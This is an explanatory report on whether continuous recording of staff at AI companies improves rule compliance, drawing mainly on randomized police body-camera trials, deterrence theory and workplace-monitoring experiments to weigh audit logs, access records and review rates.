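# Does continuous recording of AI developers and operators improve compliance?

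## What recording AI staff means and why companies are considering it

Continuous recording of AI staff means keeping a running record of what the people who build and run AI systems do with models, code and data. AI companies have begun to move toward this. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets January 2027 as the target for comprehensive records of the company's critical development work. Companies are interested partly because they expect people to follow the rules more closely when they know a record exists.

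Nobody appears to have published a trial testing whether continuous recording improves compliance among AI staff, so the answer has to come largely from other occupations. Police officers with body-worn cameras are the best-tested case. Other evidence covers employees in monitored workplaces, and hospital, police and intelligence staff whose database searches are logged. The few documented cases at AI companies help in judging how far this evidence applies to AI staff.

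### The people and the rules

A developer is someone at an AI company who can train, change, copy or release a model, such as an engineer who launches training runs. An operator runs a deployed AI system or a sensitive database and can see its data, change its settings or act on its output. One example is a support specialist at a bank who can open customers' conversations with the bank's chatbot.

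AI developers and operators work under rules they could break. A developer might copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and take them out of the company. A developer might also skip a test the company requires before release, or change a training run without approval. An operator might read a user's conversations without a work reason.

These violations leave different traces. Copying weights moves a large file, which a computer can log. A skipped test leaves only a missing entry. A log can show that someone read user data, but not whether they had cause to. An unapproved change to a training run can look like ordinary work, since developers routinely change training runs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on tampered models, cites a press account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training through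 unauthorized code changes. Little about the incident is public, but it suggests that even junior staff can do such damage.

Compliance means following the rules that apply to one's work, and it is measured by conduct rather than attitudes. If engineers made fewer unapproved copies after logging began, that would be evidence of compliance, but their saying in a survey that they take security more seriously would not yet be.

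### Why insiders worry AI companies

Insider risk is the risk that someone with legitimate access causes harm, on purpose or by carelessness. Employees don't have to break in, because they already have working passwords and know where things are. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes a danger specific to the AI industry, that an insider could not only steal an advanced model but also use it for a large cyberattack or weapons work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that insiders or outsiders have already stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two of the companies that build the most advanced models, and that many similar cases probably never became public.

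Staff at AI companies can have wide access to internal work. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with OpenAI described a shared code repository where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

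Anthropic and OpenAI are advertising more jobs in insider-threat work. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, cites counts from the job-data firm Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic had 33 such openings in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI had 22, up from 9. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator lists logs, digital forensics and access records among the possible sources of evidence. Job openings show what the companies are worried about, but not whether their countermeasures work.

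Recording staff can reveal misuse that tighter permissions, though helpful, may not prevent. An engineer who trains a model needs access to it, and permissions cannot easily distinguish a copy made for work from a stolen one. *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, similarly argues that an organization cannot stop people from using access their jobs require, but it can examine what they did with it.

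### Four kinds of record

"Recording" covers several different things. Suppose that an engineer copies a weights file at two in the morning.

A camera or screen recording would show what the engineer did, down to the windows on the screen and the keys pressed. This is the most detailed kind of record and also the most intrusive. The police equivalent is the body-worn camera, which is attached to an officer's uniform and records encounters with the public. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, treats the recording of whole computer sessions separately from ordinary logging and calls for legal and privacy advice on its use.

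An audit log is a time-stamped record of who did what in a computer system. For the nighttime copy, it would hold a line with the time, the account, the command and the result. How useful that line is depends on its detail. In the 1997 bulletin's example, a record that someone issued a delete command helps little, since the target may have been a personal file, but it helps a great deal if it also shows that the target was the log.

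Access records show who opened, copied or changed protected material, or who entered a room. They overlap with audit logs, which NIST's *audit log* glossary entry defines as covering both "system accesses and operations". They are still worth treating separately because the question they raise is whether an operator who can open a customer's file had a reason to do so. Checking this, known as access monitoring, requires information from outside the log, such as which customer had called or which case the operator was working on.

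Archived communications are stored emails, chat messages and, more recently, conversations with AI assistants. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, reported on a product for archiving such conversations at organizations whose staff use Claude. For the engineer with the weights file, a message to a competitor might show the motive, which the other records would not.

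An organization can combine all of these. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, sets out five levels of protection for the techniques behind AI progress. The third level includes software that learns each user's normal behavior and flags departures from it, along with random spot checks of desks and devices. At the fourth level, a security team correlates building-entry logs, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, the content of messages, and records of who messaged whom. Employees also reveal information in casual conversation, and the report concludes that technical controls alone cannot deal with that.

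### What starts the recording

Continuous recording runs the whole time a person is working, without that person starting it. In one version in NIST's catalogue, session recording starts automatically with the system so that the record is complete and harder to tamper with.

Event-triggered recording begins when a condition is met. The catalogue's example is suspicion of a particular individual. One reason to wait for a trigger is that recording whole sessions can slow systems and networks.

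Most of what researchers know about cameras and conduct comes from person-activated recording by police officers, who turn on their cameras themselves. In Washington, DC, for example, department rules required officers to start recording as soon as they received a call or began any police action of their own. Such rules leave room for selective activation, in which the person being recorded chooses which events the camera captures, whether or not policy allows it.

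AI companies have some advantage over police departments here, because an engineer doesn't have to switch on an audit log, but the advantage is smaller than it seems. A log can run continuously and still have low coverage, meaning that it captures only a small share of relevant conduct, because somebody has to choose which types of event it includes. Some developers also administer the systems that log them, which puts them in much the same position as an officer who can turn a camera on or off. NIST's catalogue warns that privileged users who are being audited may block the logging or alter the records, and it recommends giving control of the logs to a small, separate group.

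### Deterring, detecting and proving

A record can deter violations if people behave better because they know about it. It can help detect violations if someone examines it. It can also serve as evidence of what happened once someone suspects a violation.

People have hoped that audit records would deter misuse since computer auditing began. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, an early US government manual, says that audit trails serve to "detect and deter" penetration of a system. The 1997 bulletin states that users are less likely to attempt to get around security policy if they know that a log will record their actions. It cites no evidence for this claim, which may well be true but was an assumption when the agency wrote it. Much security practice has relied on it since. Deterrence requires that people know about the record, and the banners that warn of monitoring before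 users log in to US government computers help to inform them.

Detection, by contrast, requires someone to review the records. The bulletin describes a clerk in a personnel office who prints far more records than the average user, perhaps to sell them, and an engineer who makes heavy use of an outgoing modem in the week before quitting. An engineer at an AI lab could do the same with a cloud account. The bulletin warns that even the best audit trail has limited value without timely review, and that people can almost never review a large system's records by hand as they come in. Detection therefore depends on the review rate, the share of recorded conduct that a person or program examines.

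A record can be useful as evidence even if nobody looked at it for months and it changed nobody's behavior. Police cameras are a good example. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board, or CCRB, investigates complaints against the city's police. CCRB (2020) analyzed more than 300 fully investigated complaints with camera footage. Gotham Gazette's *Initial Report Shows Benefits and Challenges of NYPD Body Camera Program* reports the main result, which is that the board closed 76 percent of cases with sufficient evidence when it had footage and 37 percent when it did not. This is a raw comparison, and cases with footage may differ from cases without it in other ways. *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) had a firmer basis, because Chicago introduced cameras in its 22 police districts at different times, so the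 study could compare districts as the cameras arrived. With cameras, investigators dismissed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and upheld more complaints.

None of this shows that officers behaved better. In Washington, researchers looked for a change in conduct and found that cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. The results come from different cities, so they don't strictly show that a single program can provide useful evidence without deterring misconduct, but they do show why useful evidence isn't a reason to assume deterrence.

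Recording is meant both to deter violations and to detect them, and this can make its effect on compliance hard to measure. If a company finds twice as many violations after it starts logging, the raw count doesn't show whether staff are behaving worse, the same as before, or somewhat better while a much larger share of violations is caught.

### How researchers measure an effect

If violations fall in the year after a company starts recording its AI staff, the recording might be the cause, but so might a new head of security or a scandal at a competitor. A randomized trial addresses this by choosing at random who is recorded. With enough people, the two groups will be similar on average in everything else, so a later difference in violations that is too large to be chance is evidence that recording caused it.

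In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 1,189 police officers in Washington, D.C. to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed both groups for at least seven months.

Some officers randomly assigned a camera never used it, and some in the other group got one anyway, but use still differed widely, with about 665 uploaded videos per officer per year in the camera group and 14 in the other. The researchers compared officers by original assignment, whatever they then did, which is known as an intention-to-treat comparison. Comparing actual users with non-users could mislead, because officers who choose not to use their cameras may be the ones with something to hide, and the two groups would then no longer be alike. An intention-to-treat comparison measures the effect of assigning cameras rather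 than the effect of being filmed, and the two effects can differ greatly if many people ignore their assignment.

The best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more recorded uses of force per 1,000 officers per year. *About the Results*, a plain-language account by the city's research team, The Lab @ DC, adds that the data fit anything from 97 fewer to 244 more. This range is a 95 percent confidence interval. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, was 87. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors (about 171) to either side of 74, apart from rounding.

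The result is conventionally called statistically insignificant because the interval includes zero, but the effect could still be something other than zero. The data are consistent with a modest drop in the use of force or a larger rise, but they fit poorly with a drop of several hundred.

Spillover occurs when recording affects people in the unrecorded comparison group. In Washington, officers with and without assigned cameras responded together to about a third of calls. If a partner's camera makes an officer without one more careful, both groups improve and the gap between them shrinks, which can make effective cameras look ineffective. Yokum and colleagues checked for this by looking at trends over time, and saw no change in either group after the cameras arrived. But a trial elsewhere, included in CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department collection of program reviews,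 did find spillover. Complaints also fell for officers without cameras in districts where colleagues wore them, compared with officers in districts that had none.

A trial would probably be harder to run at an AI lab. Engineers share code and chat channels, so recording half of them would also capture much of what the other half does. Randomizing whole teams or offices would reduce this problem, but there would be far fewer units to compare, which would widen the confidence interval.

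## What deterrence theory predicts about recording

Nobody seems to have run a trial on AI staff, so it helps to work out what recording should do in theory, and under what conditions. The usual starting point is an economic model of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In this model, offenders can have the same motives as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts.

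In its simplest form, the model has a person break a rule when

g > p × s

where g is the gain from breaking the rule, p is the chance of being caught, and s is the cost of the sanction to the person who receives it. This version treats a 1 percent chance of losing $50,000 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $500, which many people would not.

Suppose an engineer can save a day's work, worth $1,000 to them, by changing a training run without the required approval. Getting caught would cost them a bonus and probably a promotion, together worth $50,000. The engineer gains on average from breaking the rule if the chance of getting caught is below 2 percent ($1,000 divided by $50,000).

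Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The formula doesn't capture this difference, because doubling either one has the same effect. For example, penalties in Florida rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and move to the adult courts, but a careful study of individual crime histories found only a tiny drop in offending at that age, which could easily have been chance. By contrast, in a randomized trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin adds that certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant, but it doesn't have to be severe. Being caught can bring censure from friends and a loss of standing, which may be worse than the official penalty.

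This is encouraging for recording, which works mainly by raising p. But the policies Nagin draws from the evidence mostly involve more police, or police in better-chosen places, where would-be offenders can see them before acting. An audit log is out of sight, and any detection it allows comes after the act.

### Why recording everything may change little

Because detection requires review, the chance of being caught through recording is a product of three numbers:

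p = coverage × review rate × recognition

Coverage and the review rate here refer only to breaches. Recognition is the chance that a reviewer who examines the record of a breach realizes that it shows one. The table applies this to the engineer who skips an approval, using invented figures.

| Recording and review | Coverage | Review rate | Recognition | p | Expected penalty (p × $50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
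| Partial recording, spot checks | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0042 | $210 |
| Full recording, spot checks | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | $500 |
| Full recording, a weaker reader examines everything | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | $15,000 |

Moving from partial to full recording more than doubles the chance of being caught, but the engineer still gains by skipping the approval, because the expected penalty of $500 is less than the $1,000 gain. If every record is read, the engineer loses by skipping it, even though the reader in the last row misses seven breaches in ten. Because p is a product of probabilities, it can't exceed the smallest of them, so a company that reviews a random 2 percent of its records cannot raise p above 0.02 however much it records.

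The weaker reader might be a program, which could also flag innocent changes. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes to training runs, 20 of them without approval, and the program wrongly flags 5 percent of the approved ones. It will flag 6 of the 20 breaches and 49 innocent changes, and somebody has to sort them. If the company punished people on the flags alone, deterrence would weaken, because engineers who followed the rules could still be punished. If q is the chance of being punished while innocent, the condition for breaking the rule becomes g > (p − q) × s.

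Reviewers can also catch more breaches than random spot checks would, without reading more records. Suppose they read 20 of 1,000 records, or 2 percent. If the system shows which changes lack approval, and there are 20 of them, reviewers can read those instead of a random sample. With full coverage, p then rises from 0.01 to 0.5. This works for breaches that have a visible marker, but it would not catch an engineer who used approval for one change as cover for a different one.

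All of this concerns the true chance of being caught, but people act on the chance they perceive. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler 2024), a psychologist's review of research on perceived risk, finds that people who think they are likely to be caught often break fewer rules, but that the effect is usually weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. Tyler also cites an estimate that a risk has little or no effect on behavior until people put it at around 30 percent. If a similar threshold holds for engineers, the risks in the first two rows of the table would have little or no effect on them, even with a harsher sanction. The threshold comes from research on crime, though, and an engineer with a career to lose might take a 5 percent risk more seriously than a habitual offender does.

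### When the rule-breaker controls the recorder

The first row of the table is based on the assumption that the record captures 42 percent of breaches because it captures 42 percent of everything. This is a poor assumption if people can switch off their own recording, though it would be reasonable if the gaps came from flat batteries and software faults.

In the earlier example, 420 of the 1,000 changes are recorded. If the engineers responsible for the 20 unapproved changes switch off logging for 18 of them, coverage of breaches is 10 percent, and p falls from 0.0042 to 0.001. The company would still measure its overall coverage as 42 percent. Even at 95 percent coverage, 50 changes go unrecorded, and those could include all 20 breaches.

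When people control their own recorders, coverage is likely to be lowest during violations, so average coverage is a bad guide to the chance of being caught. A gap can itself raise suspicion if the system logs each time someone stops recording, but the risk of switching off the recorder then depends on whether a reviewer follows up.

### Why an effect might fade

When a company announces that it will record everything, its staff don't know how likely they are to be caught. They have to guess, and then they learn. Suppose the engineer's first guess is 10 percent, held about as firmly as if they had watched ten breaches and seen one caught. If they then see or hear of n more breaches, of which k lead to consequences, a simple rule for updating the guess gives

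estimated p = (1 + k) / (10 + n)

After ten more breaches with no consequences, the estimate falls to 5 percent. After 40, it reaches 2 percent, the break-even point for skipping the approval, and the next breach without consequences lowers it further. A large team whose members talk about their shortcuts might reach that point quickly.

Whether this happens depends on the true p. At 0.01 (full recording with spot checks), 40 breaches in a row have about a two-in-three chance of going uncaught. At 0.30 they have practically none, and the engineer's estimate would rise. The learning account therefore predicts that deterrence will decay where review is sparse, but decay little or not at all where review is thorough and the consequences become known. It also implies that a company can deter some breaches by bluffing, but only for a while.

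Tyler describes research in which a publicized crackdown on drunk driving reduced offenses at first. Drivers then realized that the risk of being caught was low even during the crackdown, and offending returned to its earlier level.

Fading alone doesn't prove that people have learned the odds. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Potential Criticisms and Negative Consequences of Crackdowns* gives two other reasons why crackdowns wear off. Police enforce them less rigorously over time, which lowers the true p, and offenders adapt by finding ways around them. *Arrested Development*, a critique of a deterrence theory of policing, questions whether perceived risk closely follows actual risk and stresses how little researchers know about the way people update their estimates. The formula above shows how decay could happen, but real engineers may update much more slowly, or hardly at all.

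### Being watched as a cause in itself

Self-awareness theory offers a rival explanation of why recording might work, one that does not assume that people weigh the consequences of their actions. Psychologists developed it well before police wore cameras. It holds that people who know they are being observed become more conscious of their own conduct and bring it closer to what they or others consider proper. The systematic review *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) traces how camera researchers adopted this idea. The researchers who ran what was probably the first randomized camera trial combined it with deterrence, arguing that the camera makes officers self-aware and that self-aware officers comply mainly because punishment seems certain.

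Deterrence and self-awareness have different implications for how to record people. If recording works through deterrence, a camera whose footage nobody watches should stop working once people find out. If it works through self-awareness, that camera could keep working as long as people notice it. Under deterrence, a silent log and a camera on the desk should also have the same effect if they carry the same perceived risk. Under self-awareness, the camera, or at least a log with frequent reminders, should work better than a silent log.

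Both accounts allow the effect of recording to fade. Staff might learn that nobody checks, in which case news of a colleague's dismissal would help. Or they might get used to the recorder and forget it, in which case a login banner would help. A company could test this by giving some teams more reminders and others more review, then comparing violations.

Lum and colleagues identify a weakness in the self-awareness account. It requires officers to remember the camera while they are dealing with an incident, and they may not. In three studies of the people whom officers encountered, most didn't remember whether the officer had been wearing a camera. An audit log is far easier to forget because there is nothing to see. Some camera researchers have also suggested that officers may become so self-conscious on camera that they lose control of a confrontation. Similarly, an engineer at an AI lab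 might hesitate to shut down a training run that is going wrong because the record might later make the shutdown look like a mistake.

### Effort may shift to what the record measures

Even if recording improves the conduct it captures, it could make other conduct worse. The classic version of this argument is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which models an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employee chooses how much effort to put into each. The employer sees only imperfect signals of that effort, and pays a fixed wage plus an amount that depends on the signals.

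The important assumption is that how tiring the work is depends on the employee's total hours, however they divide them between tasks. If the employer pays more for one task, the employee therefore moves hours to it from another. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing. In the model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on any other task that competes with it for the employee's attention, and sometimes it is best to pay a fixed wage and ignore the measurements.

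An AI lab might log whether staff ran a required safety test but have no good record of how carefully anyone read the results. Penalizing staff for skipping tests would then lead them to run more tests and possibly read the results less carefully.

Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, looked for such a shift in a real job. They hired students to identify euro coins and monitored the quality of the work, but attached no incentives to punctuality or theft of the coins. According to the published version, monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, while punctuality fell substantially whether or not they were harsh. About 10 percent of participants stole coins, and monitoring made no difference to that. The drop in punctuality supports the objection, and the theft result also suggests that watching one part of a job won't necessarily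 make people more honest in the rest of it.

The objection applies much better to rules that take time to follow, such as those requiring tests, documentation and approvals, because this work competes with other tasks. Leaving the model weights where they are takes no time, so an engineer who stops making unapproved copies doesn't have to neglect anything else. Someone determined to take the weights, however, might look for a channel that the company doesn't record.

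Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest two remedies for when rules do take time to follow. An employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the right one, and can divide jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A lab could have one group run the release tests and keep logs to prove it, while a separate group that isn't judged on speed interprets the results.

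### Control may reduce willing effort

People often follow rules because they think they should. Recording might weaken that motive if they take it as a sign that their employer expects them to break the rules. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested a version of this in the laboratory. One participant played an employer and another played a worker, who chose how much to do for the employer. The employer could first set a minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish worker would do as little as allowed, so a minimum could only help the employer.

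Most workers did less when the employer imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the decision as a sign of distrust. The employer's earnings didn't steadily rise or fall as the minimum increased. Weak control can be worse for the employer than either strong control or none, as an invented example shows. Suppose three workers in ten would do nothing if left free to choose and the other seven would do 30 units each, for a total of 210. A minimum of 10 gets 10 units from each of the three, but if the other seven take offence and drop to 20 each, the total falls to 170. A minimum of 25 produces at least 250, however offended the workers are.

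The finding has held up in part. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one follow-up and classifies its outcome as mixed. In that follow-up, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment four times. They largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but usually found them too small to make control backfire.

An audit log also differs considerably from a minimum imposed in a laboratory experiment, because it leaves people free to work as they like. An engineer who learns that everyone's access is recorded, including executives', has less reason to take it personally. Tyler suggests that how authorities use their power matters a great deal. In one study, police were trained to listen to people, explain decisions and show respect, and then patrolled high-crime areas intensively. Crime fell and the public's view of the police improved.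 An AI lab could similarly explain what it records, limit who can see the records, and let staff respond to a flag before acting on it.

Recording still poses a risk for AI companies, because they depend on staff to report breaches as well as to follow rules. Tyler notes that people who regard an authority as legitimate are more willing to report offenses to it. Colleagues may notice things that no log can show, such as an engineer's sudden interest in another team's work. If recording makes them less willing to speak up, the company loses some of its ability to detect breaches, and recording has to make up for that loss before it brings any net benefit.

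### Spies, careless staff and people who cut corners

Recording should affect people differently depending on why they break the rules. Someone stealing model weights for a competitor or a foreign government may gain more than the sanction would take away. In that case recording cannot deter the theft, because the probability of detection, p, never exceeds 1. A spy offered $5 million who expects to lose a $300,000 job and leave the country will go ahead even if detection is certain, as long as it comes too late to stop the transfer. Some insiders act from conviction rather than for money, and Tyler finds that traditional deterrence does little against ideologically motivated violence such as terrorism. Spies are also the most likely to study the recording system and avoid it. Against them, recording is useful mainly if someone reviews it quickly enough to interrupt the theft.

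Deterrence may not prevent carelessness, because an engineer who leaves a weights file in a shared folder hasn't weighed a gain against a risk. Tyler similarly reports that deterrence works on economically motivated crimes such as burglary but not on those committed in the heat of the moment. Reminders might help careless staff, as self-awareness theory suggests, and so might an automatic message, sent within minutes, saying that the folder is open to the whole company.

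Deterrence should work best on people who know the rule and break it for a small benefit, such as an engineer who skips an approval to save a day or a support specialist who looks up a celebrity's conversations out of curiosity. They also have something to lose, so a modest penalty could be enough to deter them if they believed someone would notice.

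## Randomized trials of police body cameras

Police officers usually know the rules on force and risk their careers by breaking them, so recording should deter some officers. But officers often use force quickly and under stress, when deterrence works poorly. Trials can show what happens in practice, but they mostly count every use of force, lawful or not, because separating the two would require investigating each case. A fall in force is therefore only indirect evidence of better compliance.

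### Rialto and its 25 incidents

For years, supporters of cameras relied mainly on one trial in Rialto, California, in 2012. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, a team of two academics and the local police chief, randomly chose the shifts on which officers would wear cameras over 12 months. Motherboard's *Researchers Release Full Data from 2012 Police Body Cam Study* reports that officers used force 17 times on shifts without cameras and 8 times on shifts with them.

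The department had only 54 frontline officers, so giving cameras to half of them would have left 27 in each group. They also worked in pairs, and it would have been hard to schedule them so that both partners had cameras or neither did. Randomizing shifts instead of officers gave the researchers 988 units to compare. It also put the same officers in both arms of the trial, which removed the risk that one group happened to contain the more aggressive ones.

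But officers used force only 25 times in the 988 shifts, too few to estimate the cameras' effect precisely. If cameras made no difference and each arm had half the shifts, each incident would be equally likely to fall in either arm, and 25 incidents would split at least as unevenly as 17 to 8 about 11 percent of the time. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 80 percent less force with cameras to 9 percent more. If three of the 17 incidents had fallen in the other arm, the count would have been 14 to 11. CrimeSolutions calls the difference statistically significant, but *Monitoring Technology* (Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) describes it as barely significant at the looser 10 percent level.

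The design also allows spillover, since an officer who becomes more careful on camera may stay careful on the next shift without one. Officers in Rialto used less force than in earlier years on shifts both with and without cameras, and Ariel and colleagues concluded that the effect of being observed had spread to the shifts without them. If so, comparing the two groups of shifts understates the cameras' effect. But the fall across the whole department could have had other causes, including the police chief's other efforts to reduce force at the time.

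The same problem affects the trial's best-known result on complaints, the 88 percent fall that the Rialto police publicized. Complaints fell in both arms, and CrimeSolutions reports no significant difference between them. The evidence that cameras reduced complaints in Rialto therefore comes from a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomized one.

The trial also did not isolate the effect of the cameras. Officers wearing them told people at the start of every encounter that it was being recorded, and regularly watched their own footage. Either practice might have changed behavior.

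Later trials had mixed results. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) combined trials from several countries and found no reduction in force. *Testing the Effects of Police Body-Born Cameras on Use of Force* (Henstock and Ariel, 2017), a British trial of 430 shifts, found less force with cameras, mainly in lighter tactics such as physical restraint rather than batons or Tasers. CrimeSolutions rates an Australian randomized trial as showing harmful effects on both force and complaints.

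### Washington's null result

The Washington trial was much larger, and each officer stayed in one group throughout. The best estimate was that officers with cameras used force 74 more times per 1,000 officers per year. They also had an estimated 57 more complaints (standard error 41) and made 128 fewer disorderly-conduct arrests (standard error 277), which officers have considerable freedom to make or avoid. None of these estimates can be distinguished from zero. Yokum and colleagues published their analysis plan before they had the outcome data, and two teams ran the analysis independently, so selective analysis is unlikely to explain the result.

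The researchers found little sign that officers were failing to record. On 98 percent of days in 2016, the department averaged at least one video for every call attended by an officer with an assigned camera, and on the remaining days it came close. This check is fairly coarse, because three videos of one traffic stop can offset two calls with no video, but it makes widespread failure to record unlikely.

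Washington may also be unusual. The researchers randomized officers within each of seven police districts and found small, insignificant effects in all seven, even though the districts differed considerably in how often officers used force before the trial. But all seven districts belonged to one department, with the same rules and leadership.

Spillover is harder to dismiss. Mixed groups handled a third of calls and officers without cameras handled about another third on their own, so a colleague's camera may have been present at roughly half the calls that comparison officers attended. If the effect depends on whether any camera is at the scene, the trial would detect only about half of it. Doubling the estimate to correct for this gives 148 more uses of force per 1,000 officers, with a range from about 194 fewer to 488 more. The corrected range allows for a larger benefit than the original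 one, but the estimate is still a rise. Strong spillover also fits poorly with the lack of change in either group after the cameras arrived.

Another possibility is that Washington already had so many cameras that adding body cameras made no difference. Residents often film the police on their phones, and fixed security cameras are common. Yokum and colleagues therefore looked separately at force used at night, when officers are less exposed to other people's cameras, and again found no effect. They hadn't planned this test in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main results. If this explanation is right, AI labs, which already log much of what their engineers do, might gain less from further recording than a company that records nothing.

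The simplest explanation is that cameras had no effect on officers' conduct in Washington. Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras, or been too occupied during a confrontation to think about them. They may also have remembered the cameras but expected nobody to watch the footage. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, which call for different remedies.

### Santa Catarina and the case for finer data

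A 2018 trial in the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina had a much more favorable result. Barbosa and colleagues randomly assigned cameras to 150 officers and left 295 without. They compared dispatches, counting one as treated if at least one attending officer had been assigned a camera. Officers reported using force in 0.69 percent of untreated dispatches and 0.26 percent of treated ones, a fall of 61 percent.

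This comparison covered 13,274 dispatches, but force was rare. The percentages work out to roughly 39 uses of force without cameras and 20 with them, more than twice as many as in Rialto. The difference is well beyond what chance would usually produce, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval that runs from a fall of about 17 percent to a fall of 100 percent.

The researchers argue that earlier trials missed effects like this because they compared officers or shifts rather than individual dispatches. Officers without cameras often work beside officers who have them, so both groups in a comparison between officers include dispatches with a camera present. When the researchers compared officers instead of dispatches in their own data, the estimated fall in force shrank from 61 percent to 26.5 percent. They also gave nobody a camera on some randomly chosen days. Comparing those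 days with ordinary ones gave an estimated fall of about 16 percent, which was not statistically significant.

Dilution should produce some of this shrinkage. About a third of the officers had cameras, so if officers work in randomly formed pairs, a third of the dispatches attended by an officer without a camera will still have one present. The comparison between officers should then show about two-thirds of the true effect. On ordinary days, 58 percent of dispatches had a camera, so the comparison between days should show 58 percent of it.

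| What the researchers compared | Fall in force expected from dilution alone | Fall in force they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatches with and without a camera | – | 61% |
| Officers with and without a camera | about 41% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary days and days without cameras | about 35% | about 16% |

Dilution therefore accounts for a little more than half of the shrinkage in each case. The rest could be chance, since the coarser estimates are imprecise, or the 61 percent figure could be too high. Officers staying careful without their cameras probably doesn't explain it, because on the days without cameras, officers who normally wore them showed no detectable reduction in force compared with their colleagues. This also weakens the explanation that Ariel and colleagues gave for the fall in both arms in Rialto, although the Brazilian trial had only 24 such days.

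The argument is right that a trial comparing officers can miss a real effect, especially if half of them wear cameras, as in Washington. But that doesn't show that the Washington trial missed one, because its estimate pointed toward more force, and dilution can only shrink an effect toward zero.

Real differences between the places may matter more. In Santa Catarina, the reduction was larger in areas where police had used more force before the trial and so had more room to improve. It was also concentrated in dispatches that the control room had rated low-risk, which suggests that cameras helped keep calm situations from escalating and did less once situations were already dangerous. Police leaders strongly backed the trial, and Barbosa and colleagues warn that other departments may need similarly close supervision to get the same results.

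Force may have fallen partly or entirely because people who knew they were on camera behaved better and gave officers less reason to use it. The researchers argue that officers must have changed at least somewhat, because the reduction was statistically significant only when junior officers wore the camera, and the public sees the same camera whoever is wearing it. But force also fell when senior officers wore the camera, by 0.30 percentage points compared with 0.47 for junior officers, and the estimate for senior officers was so imprecise that the true effects could easily be equal.

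It is also unclear how the cameras had their effect, since officers recorded only 24 percent of the dispatches in which one of them had been assigned a camera. The rules required recording only when officers dealt with members of the public, which many dispatches may not have involved. In 47 percent of dispatches without cameras, officers filed no information about the nature of the incident, sometimes because they found nobody there. Even so, officers probably left many encounters unrecorded.

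### Officers report their own force

In both Washington and Santa Catarina, the figures on force come from officers' own reports. Cameras may change what officers report, because leaving out a punch is riskier when there is video of it.

If cameras make officers report a larger share of the force they use, the data can hide a real decline in force. Suppose that officers without cameras use force 100 times and report 60 of those uses, while officers with cameras use force 80 times and report 72. Reported force would be 20 percent higher with cameras, even though actual force was 20 percent lower. This bias could have hidden a benefit in the Washington trial. Yokum and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure unreported force, but consider it implausible that cameras greatly reduced it while leaving reported force almost unchanged.

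If cameras led officers in Santa Catarina to report force more fully, the true reduction in force was larger than 61 percent. Officers with cameras recorded domestic violence 69 percent more often, which is some evidence that cameras did improve reporting there. But the true reduction could also be smaller than 61 percent if officers left their cameras off and then omitted force from their reports. Recording doesn't prevent this unless someone compares the reports with the footage, and the researchers in this trial had no access to the footage.

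An AI lab would face the same difficulty if it evaluated a new logging system by counting the mistakes engineers reported. Engineers who know the log will expose a mistake have more reason to report it, so reported mistakes could rise even as actual mistakes fell. A measure the engineers don't control would be better, such as an outside audit of a random sample of work from teams with and without the system.

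### What the trials show together

In a 2020 review published by the Campbell Collaboration, Lum and colleagues combined the results of 30 randomized and non-randomized studies. They gave more weight to more precise studies and allowed the true effect to vary from place to place. Of the 30 studies, 26 measured force and 22 measured complaints, according to *Body-worn cameras* (2021), a summary by the College of Policing, Britain's professional body for police.

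| Outcome | Average change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Complaints against officers | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Assaults on or resistance to officers | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |
| Arrests | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
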